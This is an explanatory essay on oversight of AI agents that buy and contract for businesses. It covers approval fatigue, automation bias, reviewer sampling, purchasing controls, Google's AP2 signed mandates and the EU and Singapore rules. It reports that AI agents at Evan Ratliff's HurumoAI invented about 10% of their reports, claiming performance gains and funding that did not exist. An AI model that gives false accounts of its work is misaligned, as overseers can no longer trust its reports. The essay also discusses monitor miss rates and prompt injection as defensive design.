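People refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands auto mode missed mostly looked harmless to people too, so adding human approval after the automated check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

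Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers weren't risking their own files, so people doing real work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

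Many users arrange not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had set up a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions when they are new and more than 40% by their 750th session. Some of this trust is probably justified, but The Decoder notes that experienced users don't step in much more often than new ones, despite giving the agent more freedom.

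Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experts have it too. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

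Neither experiment involved contracts. A manager who has to live with a bad purchase has more reason to pay attention than a paid tester, but a contract takes much longer to read than a one-line command. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people check more carefully when they judge a whole piece of work, although some users may have rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. A shop owner might therefore do better to approve one purchasing plan for the week than 40 separate orders.

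### HurumoAI: one human and a company of agents

A manager who depends on an agent's reports has a harder time checking its work than most software developers, who can at least run the agent's code to see whether it works. The journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI in 2025 with AI agents as his co-founders and staff, and they built an app called Sloth Surf. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimates that the agents made up about 10% of what they told him. They would phone him unprompted to describe work they had never done.

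The 10% is only an impression, but even a rough figure shows how much checking such a company needs. If each statement in a report independently has a 10% chance of being false, a report with ten statements is entirely true only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. False statements probably cluster in real reports, so more reports would be entirely true than this suggests. Ratliff couldn't tell in advance which statements to check. Rock-Torcivia reports that being the only human executive made more work for him, because he constantly had to verify whether the agents' work was real.

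Some of the inventions were easy to disprove. Ash, the agent in charge of technology, reported that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, but a record of changes to the code would have shown that nobody had done any development work. Kyle, Ratliff's AI co-chief executive, claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment, which a bank statement would disprove. Both claims could be checked against a record that the agent hadn't written. For a purchase, this could be the carrier's delivery record or the supplier's confirmation.

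Requiring approval for purchases wouldn't have prevented all of the waste either. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit for running the models before he shut the agents down. They hadn't tried to buy anything, so he had no request to refuse. A limit on the agents' running costs would have stopped the conversation sooner.

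Ratliff's agents produced a working prototype within three months when he gave them a highly structured environment. But they generally couldn't keep working unless he prompted them, so having one human in charge may limit such a company's output as much as it limits its errors.

### How much one person can read

Suppose a larger firm's agents produce 300 orders and contracts a day, and a proper review takes 10 minutes each. Reading everything would take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. One reviewer with six hours available can read 36 documents, which is 12% of them. If six of the 300 are bad and the reviewer chooses at random:

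bad documents read per day = 6 × 12% = 0.72

On 46% of days, the reviewer won't read any bad documents. It would take nine such reviewers to read all 300 documents. If a firm insists that one person approve all 300 in six hours, that person has 72 seconds per document, the same average that Jeffrey Stephan had for his foreclosure papers.

The firm can improve on random choice by ranking the documents by risk and giving the reviewer the top 36.

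| How the firm chooses the 36 documents | Bad documents the reviewer reads | Bad documents nobody reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.72 on average | 5.28 on average |
| A ranking that puts half of the bad documents in the top 36 | 3 | 3 |
| A ranking that puts five of the six in the top 36 | 5 | 1 |
| By price, when all the bad documents are small orders | 0 | 6 |

The benefit depends on whether the ranking is related to the errors. Useful signs might include a new supplier, a price far from the last one paid, automatic renewal, or wording that differs from the firm's standard terms. Ordinary software, not the agent, should calculate the score from the document itself.

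A reviewer can also read a bad document and miss the error. A reviewer who reads five bad documents and notices 80% of the errors catches four. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's study, that falls to 0.68 on average, slightly fewer than a reviewer who picked documents at random but never missed an error would catch. Risky documents may also take longer to review, and at 20 minutes each, the reviewer would get through only 18.

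The reviewer should also check some documents at random, because otherwise the firm learns about the ranking's mistakes only when they cost money. Suppose that each day the reviewer reads the 30 riskiest documents, which include four of the six bad ones, and six chosen at random from the other 270. The random sample will include one of the two remaining bad documents about once every 22 or 23 working days. This is too slow to prevent many losses, but it would eventually show the firm what kind of error its ranking misses.

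Reducing the number of documents that people must read often helps more than adding reviewers. If 240 of the 300 documents use the firm's standard form with an approved supplier, software can confirm that the wording is unchanged and the price is within the limit. Reading the other 60 would take 10 hours, which two people could manage.

### Controls that don't depend on a careful reader

Firms had many purchasing controls long before AI agents, mainly to limit error and fraud by employees. Most still work when an agent places the order, but each one misses some problems.

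| Control | What it prevents | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on each order and on total spending | One very large purchase, or many small ones that add up | Bad purchases within the limits, and promises that cost nothing today |
| A list of approved suppliers | Payments to unknown or fake companies | An approved supplier that overcharges |
| Standard clauses | Unusual terms, such as automatic renewal | A wrong quantity in a blank field, or a promise in a separate email |
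| Separating whoever orders from whoever pays | One employee or agent inventing a purchase and paying for it | Errors in a record that both of them rely on |
| Matching the order, delivery and invoice | Payment for missing goods or at the wrong price | An order that was a mistake from the start |
| An independent monitor | Misconduct that is visible in the agent's messages | False claims that the monitor can't check |
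| Logs | Arguments about what the agent did, and repeated errors if somebody studies them | The original loss |
| A stop button | Further damage after someone notices a problem | Orders already placed, and problems nobody notices |

Accountants call the comparison of order, delivery and invoice a three-way match. Suppose the gift shop orders 200 mugs at $5, an employee counts 180 in the delivery, and the supplier bills for 200 mugs at $5.40, or $1,080. The shop owes only 180 × $5 = $900. Software can find the $180 difference and hold the payment without a language model. But if the agent ordered 2,000 mugs by mistake and the supplier delivered and billed for exactly 2,000, all three records would match and the check would miss the mistake.

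Separating orders from payments is harder with agents than with human employees, who have their own memories and their own reasons to refuse. Two agents that run on the same model and share the same notes may have neither, as the AI supervisor in Project Vend showed. The separation should therefore depend on what each system can do, with the ordering agent having no access to the bank account and the payment software paying only invoices that pass the match. A person should approve any change to a supplier's bank details after calling a phone number already on file, because a thief who has broken into the supplier's email account can send a convincing invoice.

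Monitors work better when they have more information about what they are protecting. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode with simulated attacks on coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public or a private location. Anthropic reports that the check's miss rate on attacks designed to be difficult fell from 12% to 7%. A purchasing monitor would need the price list, the approved terms and the real delivery records. With only the agent's emails, it would miss the kind of invented claims that Andon Labs' monitors missed.

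A stop can also be automatic. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A shop could use a similar rule and suspend its agent's ordering after three rejected orders. Someone would still have to take over the open orders, so the software should keep a list of them outside the agent's notes.

Standard clauses and spending limits are cheap and work at any volume, so a firm should normally set them up before it hires reviewers. They prevent only mistakes someone could describe in advance, so reviewers handle the unusual ones.

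### Signed mandates, step by step

Suppliers can't see a limit set in the shop's own software, which was the shop's problem with the $60,000 mug order. A signed mandate gives the seller proof of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It is a record digitally signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record was signed with that secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

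Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses such mandates, in September 2025. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes the first version, which had an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate". The current version, 0.2, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard system. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how the parties communicate a user's permission, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of what the user approved.

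Suppose the gift shop's owner wants 200 mugs for no more than $1,100 and won't be available when the agent finds them. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would work roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable mugs, the quantity and the allowed sellers. The Payment Mandate sets the maximum of $1,100 and can also restrict who receives the money and which card the agent uses. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
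2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the limits to the owner. The owner confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The owner leaves. The agent finds 200 mugs for $1,050, and the seller sends it a signed offer.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this particular purchase. Both contain a code calculated from the seller's offer, so changing even one character of the offer would break the link.
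5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the company that holds the owner's payment details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the signatures and the limits, then releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the seller, which checks that the order matches what the owner allowed.
7. The seller's payment processor checks the payment and its link to the order. The seller and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

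If the owner is available, the trusted surface shows the final order instead, and the owner signs the closed mandates directly. A seller or wallet that can't confirm that an order fits the limits can also bring the owner back to approve it.

A completed set of mandates is strong evidence that someone using the owner's key approved the limits and that the agent's order stayed within them. A supplier could use the mandates to show that the order was the shop's act. If the agent had exceeded the limit, they would help the shop just as much, because the supplier could have seen the limit.

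The mandates don't prove that the signer read the screen. The café owner in *L'Estrange* could have signed one with a fingerprint as carelessly as she signed the order form. The mandates also don't show that an employee who approved a purchase had the authority to commit the company, so a firm would have to control who can sign and for how much.

A valid mandate also does not mean that the agent understood its task. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves it to others to decide how an agent works out what the user wants. If the owner asked for plain white mugs and the agent listed a patterned one, the owner's last chance to notice the mistake may be when they check the trusted surface.

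The protocol also can't guarantee a good purchase. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and use the limits to cap the loss. If planted text persuades the agent to pay $1,100 for mugs that other sellers offer at $900, the mandates remain valid. An owner who sets a high maximum to avoid interruptions therefore also allows a larger loss on a bad purchase.

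Some of the protection depends on checks by other companies. The seller checks whether the goods match the Checkout Mandate, although a dishonest seller is one of the parties the shop needs protection from. The wallet checks the amount and the payee, but the Payment Mandate doesn't list the goods. The owner could later combine the two records to prove that the seller had ignored the limits. The rules also forbid an agent from using one mandate for several overlapping purchases, but they don't require payment companies to reject such attempts, only allow it. A firm should ask its wallet provider whether it rejects them.

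A receipt shows that the seller accepted the order or that the payment went through, but not that 200 mugs arrived unbroken. The specification doesn't define how to resolve disputes, so contract law and the payment company's rules still determine who bears the loss. The protocol also covers only purchases made through a checkout, so it doesn't apply to promises an agent makes by email.

### What the EU and Singapore require

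Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act. Ordinary purchasing and pricing are not on the list, though pricing life and health insurance for individuals is. The list also includes several kinds of AI for managing workers, such as systems that select job applicants, influence promotions or dismissals, or monitor performance. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, Article 14 would therefore probably not apply when Mona orders 120 eggs,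 but could apply when it interviews baristas. A firm could avoid the extra duties for its purchasing agent by using a separate agent to manage staff.

These duties don't apply yet, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Type of high-risk AI | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, including some in employment | 2 December 2027 |
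| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. This includes Article 14, which is in section 2. A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasoning.

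Other parts of the Act already apply to businesses that use purchasing agents. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This probably covers a supplier's sales staff who receive an agent's emails. Firms must also take steps to help their employees understand the AI they use, although the amendments removed the duty to ensure that each person reaches a sufficient level of understanding.

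Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, because a reviewer with 72 seconds per contract has no time to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between AI providers and the companies that use their systems. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but only the employer can decide how many documents each person has to approve.

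Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A firm could require the same for its largest contracts, but each person would need to do their own check. The Kansas briefs had five signatures, yet had gone unchecked.

Singapore's framework is only guidance, but it covers far more of what a purchasing agent does. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses that deploy agents. In the framework, IMDA advises firms to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits to check whether human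 oversight still works.

### The case against more approvals

Each approval costs money. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, a 10-minute review costs $5. It is worth doing if:

chance of an error × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

If 2% of orders are bad, as with six in 300, and a bad order wastes its full value, a reviewer who catches half of the errors saves an average of 1% of an order's value. A $5 review is then worthwhile for orders above $500. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's study, the threshold rises to about $1,840, and at 5% it rises to $5,000. If waiting for approval also costs the shop $10 in missed sales, the threshold for a reviewer who catches half of the errors rises from $500 to $1,500. A firm could use this calculation with its own error rates to choose its approval threshold, instead of picking a round number.

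Another objection to human sign-off is that reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company responded in August 2026 by making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code subscriptions. If reviewers at other firms also get worse over a session, the hundredth approval of the day is probably worth very little, and the riskiest documents should come first.

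Approvals can also make a firm feel safer than it is. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. For example, a purchasing manager might set looser spending limits because the finance department approves every order, while the finance department approves orders quickly because the limits exist.

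These are good arguments against requiring human approval for every action, but they don't justify removing it entirely. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands still misses 11%, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. Someone who reviews three unusual contracts a day will probably read them more carefully than a tester reads a fiftieth routine request. People may also know things that aren't recorded in any software, for example that the shop is about to move to smaller premises and shouldn't order 2,000 mugs.

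The disagreement is partly about how well a firm's own reviewers perform, which the firm can measure. It could copy the design of Anthropic's study and add ten faulty orders to the queue each month, and have software block them whatever the reviewer decides. The firm should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not which orders are fake. If a reviewer approves eight of the ten, the firm should give that person fewer documents and more time before it requires another signature.
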